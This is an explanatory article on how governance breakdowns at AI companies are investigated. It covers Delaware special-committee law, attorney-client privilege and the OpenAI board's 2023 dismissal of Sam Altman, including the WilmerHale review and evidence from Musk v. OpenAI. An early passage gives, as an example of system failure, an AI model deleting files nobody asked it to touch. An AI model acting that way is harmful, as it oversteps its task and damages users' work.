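# How governance breakdowns inside AI companies are investigated and reported

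## What counts as a governance breakdown, and who can investigate one

A governance breakdown is a failure in the way people direct or oversee a company. For example, a board of directors may lose trust in its chief executive, or managers may launch a product without showing it to the committee that had to approve it. There are only a few ways to establish what happened. The company can hire lawyers to investigate, a public authority can investigate, one side can sue, or a government can appoint a board of inquiry. These methods are much older than the AI industry, but AI companies have needed them at least since November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

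A governance breakdown is different from a failure of an AI system, in which a model does something harmful or unintended, such as giving dangerous medical advice or deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. AI incident-reporting laws deal mainly with system failures. Investigators study logs and test results to understand a system failure, but for a governance breakdown they read emails and board minutes and ask people what they knew, and those people often disagree. Either failure can happen without the other. If a company releases a chatbot that its safety committee never reviewed, oversight has failed even if the chatbot is harmless. A well-run company can also release a model with a fault that no reasonable test would have caught.

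A governance breakdown occurs when directors can no longer rely on what executives tell them, or when executives bypass the people who should check their decisions. A dispute between directors and executives is not necessarily a breakdown, since directors who replace a chief executive over strategy are doing their job.

### Why a boardroom dispute can matter to outsiders

In an ordinary US corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and removes the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. These decisions mostly affect people with money in the company. At an AI company, the board may also decide whether to release a new model to the public.

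OpenAI is the clearest case. It announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee has four members under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, who told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, on conditions. One condition, in a memorandum between the company and the California Attorney General (2025), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and regards this one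 as the most important.

Such a rule depends on the directors having accurate information. If executives mislead the committee, or a feud drives its members out, the public loses a protection that two states negotiated.

It is harder to see how the power works in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the delay by saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). So companies do stop releases, but we can't tell from this episode what part, if any, the board played.

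At other companies, it is unclear even on paper who makes the final decision or holds a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The scores measure written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Still, an investigator at a company with a vague policy would have to start by working out who should have made the decision.

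### Whom the directors answer to

A company's legal form affects who can demand an investigation. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation can vote directors out or sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

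A nonprofit parent controls OpenAI's business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit kept the power to name and remove the business's directors after the restructuring. That power would be a weak check if the same people sat on both boards. Delaware therefore required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The state's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

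The business itself is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same form, plus a trust holding a special class of shares that by design elects three of five directors. *Amoral Drift* reports that scholars have doubts about the form because the people a company affects get no right to sue, and courts defer heavily to directors on how they balance these interests. A member of the public who suspects that executives bypassed a safety committee therefore usually can't force an inquiry under any of these arrangements. An attorney general, a shareholder or the directors would have the standing to seek one, but only if they wanted to.

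### Special committees and their independence

Directors who want an inquiry may themselves be involved in the problem. The board can then appoint a special committee of a few directors who have no stake in it, and give the committee the board's authority over the matter. The committee usually hires its own lawyers.

The Delaware courts have examined most closely whether to trust such committees in derivative suits, where a shareholder sues in the company's name, often against its own directors. Normally the board decides whether a company sues anyone. If at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone who does, the shareholder can sue without first asking the board to. The board can then try to regain control of the case through a special litigation committee, which investigates and may ask the court to dismiss it.

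In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981) every director had been a defendant when the suit began. Four years later, as Casebriefs, a site of case summaries, recounts, a board with a changed membership appointed two new directors as an "Independent Investigation Committee". The Delaware Supreme Court answered with a test in two steps:

1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable bases for its conclusions. The court presumes none of this.
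2. If the company succeeds, the court may still apply its own business judgment and ask whether ending the suit is in the company's interest.

The committee must also hand over a thorough written record of its investigation, a requirement that the court in *Kaplan v. Wyatt* later quoted. Few internal investigations outside this setting have to produce such a record.

The best-known failure at the first step came in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2003. Four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares in January 2001, weeks before it announced disappointing results. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold more than $894 million worth. Shareholders alleged insider trading, and Oracle formed a committee of two directors who had joined the board later to investigate. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses and met with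 the committee 35 times. Its 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle shouldn't sue the four directors.

Both committee members, however, were professors at Stanford University. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of them. Another had given the university millions and chaired the advisory board of a research institute there. Ellison had been discussing a proposed $170 million scholarship programme with Stanford. The judge, Leo Strine, saw no sign that anyone controlled the two professors, who had tenure and couldn't easily be punished, but he still refused to end the suit. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and a person in their position would find it hard to judge these men without thinking of the connections. He ruled against Oracle because it had the burden of proof and had left a reasonable doubt about their independence. He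 did not infer that the professors would go easy on anyone, since such ties can also make an investigator harsher. The committee's enormous report also hurt Oracle's case by omitting several of the ties, including $11.7 million in gifts from a foundation that one of the accused chaired.

Investigators can know the people involved and still count as independent, though. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners* (2022), one member of a restaurant chain's committee had dined about twenty times with a founder of the investment firm that a shareholder was suing. The majority acknowledged that this was closer than one would ordinarily expect, but accepted the committee over a dissent. The committee's members had disclosed their connections at the outset, joined the board after the events in question, faced no liability themselves and used lawyers with no earlier tie to the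 company.

*Oracle* is the exception, since courts rarely turn down such a committee (Dallum, 2009). A committee's decision is not always final even within its own company. The law firm Morris James describes a 2020 dispute at the office-rental company WeWork, in which one special committee had sued the investor SoftBank and the court refused to let a second committee drop the suit.

The larger limitation is that judges apply the *Zapata* test only when a committee asks to end a lawsuit. A board that appoints two directors to review the dismissal of a chief executive doesn't need a court's approval, and no judge will examine who recruited those directors or what social ties they have unless somebody sues. The Delaware cases are therefore a good source of questions to ask about a committee, but in most breakdowns at AI companies nobody is responsible for asking them.

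### The routes of inquiry and four questions to ask of each

Four questions apply to any investigation: who appoints the investigator, what the scope is, what the investigator can compel, and what the public gets to read. The scope deserves more suspicion than it usually receives. If a board hires an outside firm to find out whether directors had grounds to dismiss an executive, the firm can answer truthfully without examining whether the company was testing its models properly.

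| Route | Who appoints | Scope | What it can compel | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | The company or a committee of its board, which is the client | Whatever the client puts in the terms of reference | Nothing by law, though the company can open its files and order staff to cooperate | What the client chooses |
| Regulator | The authority, which may investigate itself or order the company to engage an outside expert | The laws the authority enforces | Documents and testimony, usually by subpoena | Charges and settlements; often little if the authority closes the case |
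| Litigation | Nobody; one party sues | The claims in the suit | Documents and sworn testimony, through discovery | Filings and trial evidence, except what a judge seals |
| Public board | A government or legislature | Its founding order or statute, often including wider causes | Varies: some boards have subpoena power, others rely on cooperation | Usually a full report |

A law-firm investigation is the quickest to start, but it is also the kind the company controls most, and former employees can decline to talk. Litigation can uncover more, but it requires someone with a claim and the money to pursue it, and a settlement can end it before the evidence comes out. Shareholders can sometimes get documents earlier. The plaintiff in *Diep* obtained company records through a statutory demand before suing.

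One investigation often leads to another. For example, a regulator may ask a company's lawyers what their internal investigation found, and a private litigant may then ask for whatever the regulator received. Much of what outsiders eventually learn depends on the rules for these disclosures.

### Privilege, and how a company loses it

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to give courts and opponents its confidential communications with a lawyer if they were made to get legal advice. With a company, it is less obvious who the client is, so it may be unclear whether the privilege covers what a middle manager tells a lawyer in an interview.

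In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees outside senior management tell a company's lawyers. The general counsel of Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials. The company's lawyers sent a questionnaire to all its foreign managers and interviewed them and other staff. Upjohn then voluntarily reported the payments, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. An appeals court held that the privilege did not cover employees outside the "control group", the people who direct what the company does with its lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees can also get a company into legal trouble and often have the facts its lawyers need. Upjohn's employees had talked to the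 lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about their own work, and knew that the purpose was legal advice for the company.

The Court also gave strong protection to the lawyers' notes as "work product", material that lawyers prepare with litigation in mind, because they reveal the lawyers' thinking. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If a lawyer interviews an employee about a meeting, an opponent who can't get the interview memo can still question the employee under oath about the meeting.

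Because the privilege belongs to the company, lawyers now open such interviews with an *Upjohn* warning. The lawyer explains that she represents the company (or the committee that hired her), not the employee. The conversation is confidential, but only the client can waive that confidentiality, and the client may share what the employee says, even with the authorities, without asking the employee. This warning may well make an engineer hesitate to voice doubts about the chief executive.

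Giving up the protection is called waiver, and it can happen unintentionally. In 2012 General Cable, a wire manufacturer, hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate accounting errors at its Brazilian subsidiary. The firm told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about the investigation and later briefed the agency's staff orally on 12 witness interviews, but it handed over no notes. The company settled in 2016, and the SEC sued several former executives, who subpoenaed the law firm for its interview memoranda.

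*Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection*, by Ceresney, Yannett and colleagues, recounts *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), in which a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected the firm's argument that talking about its interview memoranda was different from producing them. A disclosure waives work product protection if it substantially increases an adversary's chance of getting the material. The judge found the firm's oral briefings detailed enough to be the "functional equivalent" of the memoranda, and said the firm would have had a stronger case if it had given only vague references or general impressions. The firm had also given all its interview memoranda to the company's auditor, Deloitte, but this did not waive protection because the auditor and the company shared a common interest.

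*Herrera* is a narrow precedent. It concerned work product rather than attorney-client privilege, and it came from a magistrate judge, whom Morgan Lewis promptly asked to reconsider. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out that the waiver covered only the interviews Morgan Lewis had summarised for the SEC. The ruling still matters because regulators reward companies for sharing facts, and a company must now weigh that reward against the risk of helping future plaintiffs. Ceresney and colleagues, who advise companies in this position, suggest that lawyers may give regulators higher-level summaries and let them conduct their own interviews. A board that expects lawsuits has a similar reason to publish a few paragraphs instead of a report, and readers cannot tell whether legal caution or embarrassment kept them short.

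## OpenAI, 2023–24: the law-firm review of Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday night to take him back. A law firm then spent three months investigating what had happened. OpenAI published about 400 words on the results, and outsiders learned only two years later that the firm had never written a report.

### Five days in November

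Four of OpenAI's six directors decided to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner; Tasha McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They also removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from the board, and he quit the company in protest. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which 9to5Mac (2024) described as the vaguest of reasons.

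The directors who dismissed Altman told even their most important partners little about why. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissal to him. The investigative reporter Ronan Farrow, who spent eighteen months on the story with Andrew Marantz for *The New Yorker*, described the confusion in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Investors looked for the usual causes of such a sudden firing, like embezzlement. Few people heard the directors' actual argument, which was that many smaller deceptions add up, and that this matters more at a company building a dangerous technology.

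The technology journalist Heath reports in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing* that most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and that Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned as chief executive under the agreement that ended the standoff, but did not yet rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the remaining seat.

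### How OpenAI chose the overseers

According to Farrow, the departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of leaving, so the idea came from Altman's critics. It is less clear who chose the investigators.

Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Farrow describes Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman helped install, and Fortune (2023) reported at the time that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". These accounts are compatible, because any deal required both sides to accept the names. Altman also texted Nadella, the head of OpenAI's main financial backer, about who would handle the investigation into Altman himself. The text doesn't prove that he picked the overseers.

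Altman was open with his staff about expecting to stay involved. In his message to the company on his return, he thanked Taylor and Summers, among others, for having "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. He said that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would improve the company's governance and oversee an independent review, and that he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps". This may have been mere courtesy, but the subject of an investigation shouldn't work closely on it with the people overseeing it.

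Taylor promised an independent committee of the board, and on 8 December he announced that it consisted of himself and Summers. Leaving out D'Angelo was sensible because he had taken part in the dismissal and was an obvious witness.

Taylor and Summers joined the board after the events under review, a fact that the Delaware court in *Diep* counted in favour of the committee members there. But they got their seats in the same agreement that gave Altman back his job, so a finding that the old board had been right to dismiss him would have cast doubt on that agreement. OpenAI's announcements of the review and its results don't mention any check of the two men's ties to Altman. No judge examined those ties, because the committee wasn't asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit.

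The committee interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale, where partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor, was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Companies regularly hire WilmerHale for internal investigations, so it had relevant experience but also a commercial interest in being a firm that boards like to hire. In December 2023, when the investigation had barely begun, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor in private practice, told Bloomberg Law that the review felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

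### What WilmerHale did and what it found

The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including some with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. They also "evaluated various corporate actions", a phrase that OpenAI didn't explain. They briefed the committee several times on their progress and conclusions.

OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024, together with a summary that the committee released. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

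- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November;
- the old board's public statement that day "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales";
- the directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and didn't expect it to destabilise the company;
- their decision did not stem from worries about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast development was moving, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners;
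- they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns;
- they "acted within [the board's] broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both. Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

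The lawyers' findings are separate from the directors' conclusions. When Taylor said "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI, "we" meant the board. The summary does not attribute that opinion to WilmerHale. Before the three newcomers arrived, the board had three members, two of whom made up the committee. If the newcomers didn't vote, the committee needed only D'Angelo's agreement for a unanimous decision.

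### What "did not mandate removal" means

If Altman had lied to the directors several times about important matters, dismissing him would have been within their discretion, since a US board can normally replace a chief executive for almost any reason it honestly thinks is good for the organisation. A careful lawyer could still write that his conduct did not mandate removal, because the board could have warned him or watched him more closely instead.

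If Altman had instead told the truth throughout and the directors had misunderstood him, they would still have acted within their discretion, which covers honest mistakes. His conduct would certainly not have mandated removal. Both phrases are therefore true in either case, so readers can't tell from them whether the directors' complaints were accurate.

The phrases rule out that the old board exceeded its powers, and that WilmerHale found conduct, such as a large fraud, that would have left any board no choice but to dismiss Altman. They don't rule out a finding that he lied to the board, because we don't know whether the standard the lawyers applied would have required dismissal for lying. "Mandate" could refer to a legal duty, a company policy or the lawyers' own idea of good practice, and the committee never specified which.

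The finding about the old board's public statement has a similar limit. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had given their real reasons, which is evidence against a hidden motive. But the lawyers could have verified that the directors thought Altman lacked candour without deciding whether that belief was correct.

Some journalists took the summary to mean more than this. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". This is close to the original, but "cleared" suggests an exoneration. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the review had absolved the old board but also found that it should not have fired Altman. WilmerHale criticised how the directors dismissed Altman, but the summary contains no finding that they should have kept him.

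The finding on safety is also limited to the directors' motives. WilmerHale didn't report that OpenAI's products were safe or that its safety procedures worked. The firm ruled out the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners as a motive, but not what Altman told the board, which had been the subject of the complaint in November.

### What the committee left out

The most important omission is Altman's conduct, since the committee gave no example of anything he said, did or withheld. WilmerHale examined "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the old board, plus "additional issues" that its own lawyers identified. The committee named none of these issues in its summary, so readers can't tell whether the additional ones made Altman look better or worse. Heath called the document "frustratingly light on details".

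Readers also can't assess the evidence. The committee didn't list the witnesses or confirm that Altman was one of them, though he belonged to two of the groups it described, the old board and the executives. It reported that "many" employees cooperated, but not whether anyone refused. A law firm can't force anyone to talk, so it matters who declined, particularly if they had complaints.

OpenAI didn't publish the terms of reference. *An OA update*, a forum post from early 2024, relayed hearsay that the investigators were looking narrowly at the firing and were not offering witnesses confidentiality. The additional issues in the summary suggest a slightly wider scope. The confidentiality claim is plausible, given the standard *Upjohn* warning. Altman was running the company again by December 2023, so employees with something to say against him had good reason to be careful.

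Finally, outsiders can't judge whether the reforms address what went wrong. OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees, including one on mission and strategy. None of the published findings concerns conflicts of interest or employees who were afraid to speak up. According to Heath, people had raised concerns about conflicts of interest from Altman's other investments, but OpenAI didn't elaborate on how it would strengthen the policy.

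### The old and new directors argue over the review

On the day OpenAI announced the results, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable (Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*, 2024). So at least two witnesses had raised serious matters, and the committee hadn't disclosed how WilmerHale had assessed them.

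Altman told reporters that day that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", and apologised for having believed that this person was harming OpenAI. He wouldn't go into detail. Heath connects the remark to a widely reported quarrel with Toner over an academic paper she co-wrote that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. The summary doesn't mention the quarrel.

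The argument resumed in late May 2024, when Toner and McCauley published an article in *The Economist* whose title, according to Business Insider, included the words "AI firms mustn't govern themselves". Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reports that they stood by the dismissal and wrote that later developments, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for self-governance at OpenAI. They also accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder.

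Toner gave examples in a podcast that week. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, quotes her at length in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't know how well those were working. She also said that after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

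Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* on 30 May, rejecting the claims. They said that WilmerHale had interviewed both women and that the committee had carefully considered the women's accounts. They quoted the finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They also said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may be why nobody thought to alert the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account of how the directors found out.

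The reply is weak on the main point because Altman's behaviour towards the new directors is poor evidence of how he had treated the old ones, especially since he knew for half of those six months that the new directors were overseeing an investigation of him. Taylor and Summers also overstated the finding they quoted. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated replacing Altman. The published finding is about why the directors acted. It doesn't address whether they had a safety problem that would have justified acting.

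Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers were rebutting a claim the old board had never made. The board had dismissed Altman over candour, a word Taylor and Summers never used in their article. Marcus is right, and Toner's example of the safety processes shows why the distinction between trust and safety is misleading. If a chief executive gives directors wrong information about safety checks, a lawyer may classify the problem as a loss of trust, but the directors can also no longer oversee safety.

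Marcus is less convincing when he infers that Altman must have contributed to the breakdown because OpenAI didn't report that the directors had imagined it. The committee published nothing on the causes of the breakdown, and its silence isn't evidence for either side. Toner and McCauley had described incidents without releasing documents. Each side could claim that the review was consistent with its position, and readers couldn't check. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty again in 2026, under oath.

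### The missing report

In 2024 nearly everyone assumed that a full report existed. Techlife News wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report", and Marcus also assumed there was one. Bloomberg Law had been more careful in December 2023, writing that a key question was whether WilmerHale would produce a written report at all. WilmerHale declined to comment then, and Taylor's spokeswoman offered no information about the investigation.

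In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the investigation had produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Much of their article concerned memos in which Sutskever and another former colleague had compiled Altman's alleged deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow told The Verge they had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. Many of the legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary, and many people at OpenAI were shocked. He contrasted it with the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, in which the same firm, under an earlier name, produced reports of hundreds of pages that became public. One of OpenAI's new directors, however, saw no need for a written report.

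Because nothing was put on paper, it matters a great deal who received the briefing. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told the reporters this was a lie. Farrow thinks Altman's answer was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. The source is anonymous, so outsiders have to trust Farrow's judgement. Still, Farrow says some board members have complained that the briefing should have happened, which would be odd if they had received one.

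OpenAI's March 2024 summary doesn't make clear whether every director had heard the review's findings before voting. According to the summary, the committee expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings". The full board acted on the record that WilmerHale had developed and on the committee's recommendation.

### Was there a good reason to write nothing down?

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like law-firm investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the results. He said publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest. But privilege covers confidential written reports to a client as well as conversations, so it can't by itself explain why WilmerHale wrote no report.

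A better explanation is that someone can leak a report, or the company can share it with an outsider and lose its protection in court, as in the General Cable case. OpenAI had particular cause for concern in early 2024. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing it, and regulators were looking at its partnership with Microsoft. Altman was also complaining to reporters about leaks by "people with an agenda". A leaked report could have harmed any employees it identified as his critics, and spread unproven accusations against him.

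These are serious reasons not to publish everything the lawyers learned, but much weaker reasons not to give the directors a confidential report. WilmerHale could have written one for the board, kept the copies under its own control and helped the committee prepare a public version without names. The remaining risk is that a court might one day order the company to hand over the confidential version, but companies routinely accept that risk when their lawyers put sensitive advice in writing.

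An oral report becomes harder to consult as the people who heard it leave. Bloomberg Law's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reports that Summers resigned in November 2025 after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Of the two directors who had overseen the review, only Taylor remained on the board. A director who joined later and wanted to know what WilmerHale had concluded about the chief executive would have had to ask Taylor or the lawyers. That is a poor arrangement for a board that has to decide whether it can rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety.

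An investigation that leaves no report is also much harder to check. The judge in *Oracle* could spot what the committee had omitted only because he had its report to read. Nobody can look for similar gaps in WilmerHale's conclusions. Farrow points out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, its shareholders could demand the documents behind the review under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which gives them a right to inspect company records. They could ask for board minutes and perhaps some of the 30,000 documents. But there is no report to inspect, and US law gives lawyers' interview notes some of its strongest protection against disclosure.

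The secrecy may also have hurt investors. Some who fought for Altman's return told Farrow and Marantz that they had acted on partial information and should have been more concerned. A fuller account in March 2024 could have confirmed or dispelled their doubts. James Park, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had warned in Bloomberg Law before the review was finished that if OpenAI were secretive, "it would seem like they have something to hide". OpenAI has made it very difficult to show that it had nothing to hide, although the lack of a report is not evidence that it did.

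## Musk v. OpenAI, 2024–26: what a lawsuit brought out

Most of the sworn evidence about Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit over whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, while WilmerHale was still investigating, and brought a federal case that August. By the trial, the defendants were OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

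Musk's two main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets for something other than their charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that in fairness belong to someone else). He wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. OpenAI replied that Musk, who had started the rival company xAI in 2023, was trying to damage a competitor.

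### How the dismissal became evidence

In July 2025, a magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the board's dismissal of Altman. Musk had left the board more than five years before the dismissal, so the connection to his case wasn't obvious, but the judge agreed that the documents were relevant to his charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* identifies the judge as Thomas Hixson.

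Honesty was plausibly relevant to the case for two reasons. A nonprofit's directors can't hold a company to its mission if its chief executive misinforms them. Musk's case also depended on what the founders had promised each other years earlier, so jurors would have to decide whether to trust his memory or Altman's. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

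The lawyers then took depositions, in which witnesses answer both sides' questions under oath before the trial. Sutskever's deposition, on 1 October 2025, ended in a quarrel over a memo he had written about Brockman. Musk's lawyer complained that Sutskever hadn't produced it, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that nobody had asked for it. Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand it over, which WilmerHale had no power to do. According to MLex (2025), Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order by the end of the month and noted that the board had reviewed the memo before dismissing Altman.

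Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. They included parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Toner, McCauley, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (TechYes, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. From 4 May, anyone could listen to it live (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026).

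### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's conduct with the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and that they then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. The resulting memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination".

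Accounts of the memo's length differ, but in the deposition transcript Sutskever confirmed that it was 52 pages, the figure given by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. The page numbers in the evidence are consistent with this. The lawyers treated page 529 as the memo's second page and went on to discuss page 570, and a 52-page document starting on page 528 would end on page 579. Higher figures may include the separate memo about Brockman, whose length isn't public.

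Accounts also differ on how long he worked on it. In his deposition, he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, while Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he spent a year gathering the evidence. He said he hadn't planned the removal, because it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

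Sutskever sent the memo to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then questioned Sutskever about his sources. He said most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. The memo's claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs also came from her, and he hadn't checked them with the people who would know. He had suggested colleagues the directors might talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

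These admissions weaken the memo as proof, though they don't show that its claims were false. When Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026, he confirmed what he had written and said he had later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune (2026)).

### Murati on the safety review

The lawsuit also produced a firsthand account of one of the memo's most serious episodes, under Sutskever's heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason Kwon had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and the DSB, or deployment safety board, was an internal group that reviewed new models.

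In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through that board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said, "No." TechYes (2026) adds that she had checked with Kwon after talking to Altman. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes this exchange as perhaps the most striking part of her testimony.

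There is sworn evidence that Altman misled a senior executive about a safety check, but Sutskever's testimony doesn't establish that the model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, skipped the check. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, and that he had realised in hindsight that he didn't know whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati herself described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work.

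### Toner and McCauley on board oversight

Jurors also saw Toner and McCauley on video. Toner said no single event had led to the dismissal. She cited a "pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as well as complaints from two of his senior managers. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a fuller answer, in which she also cited "his manipulation of board processes".

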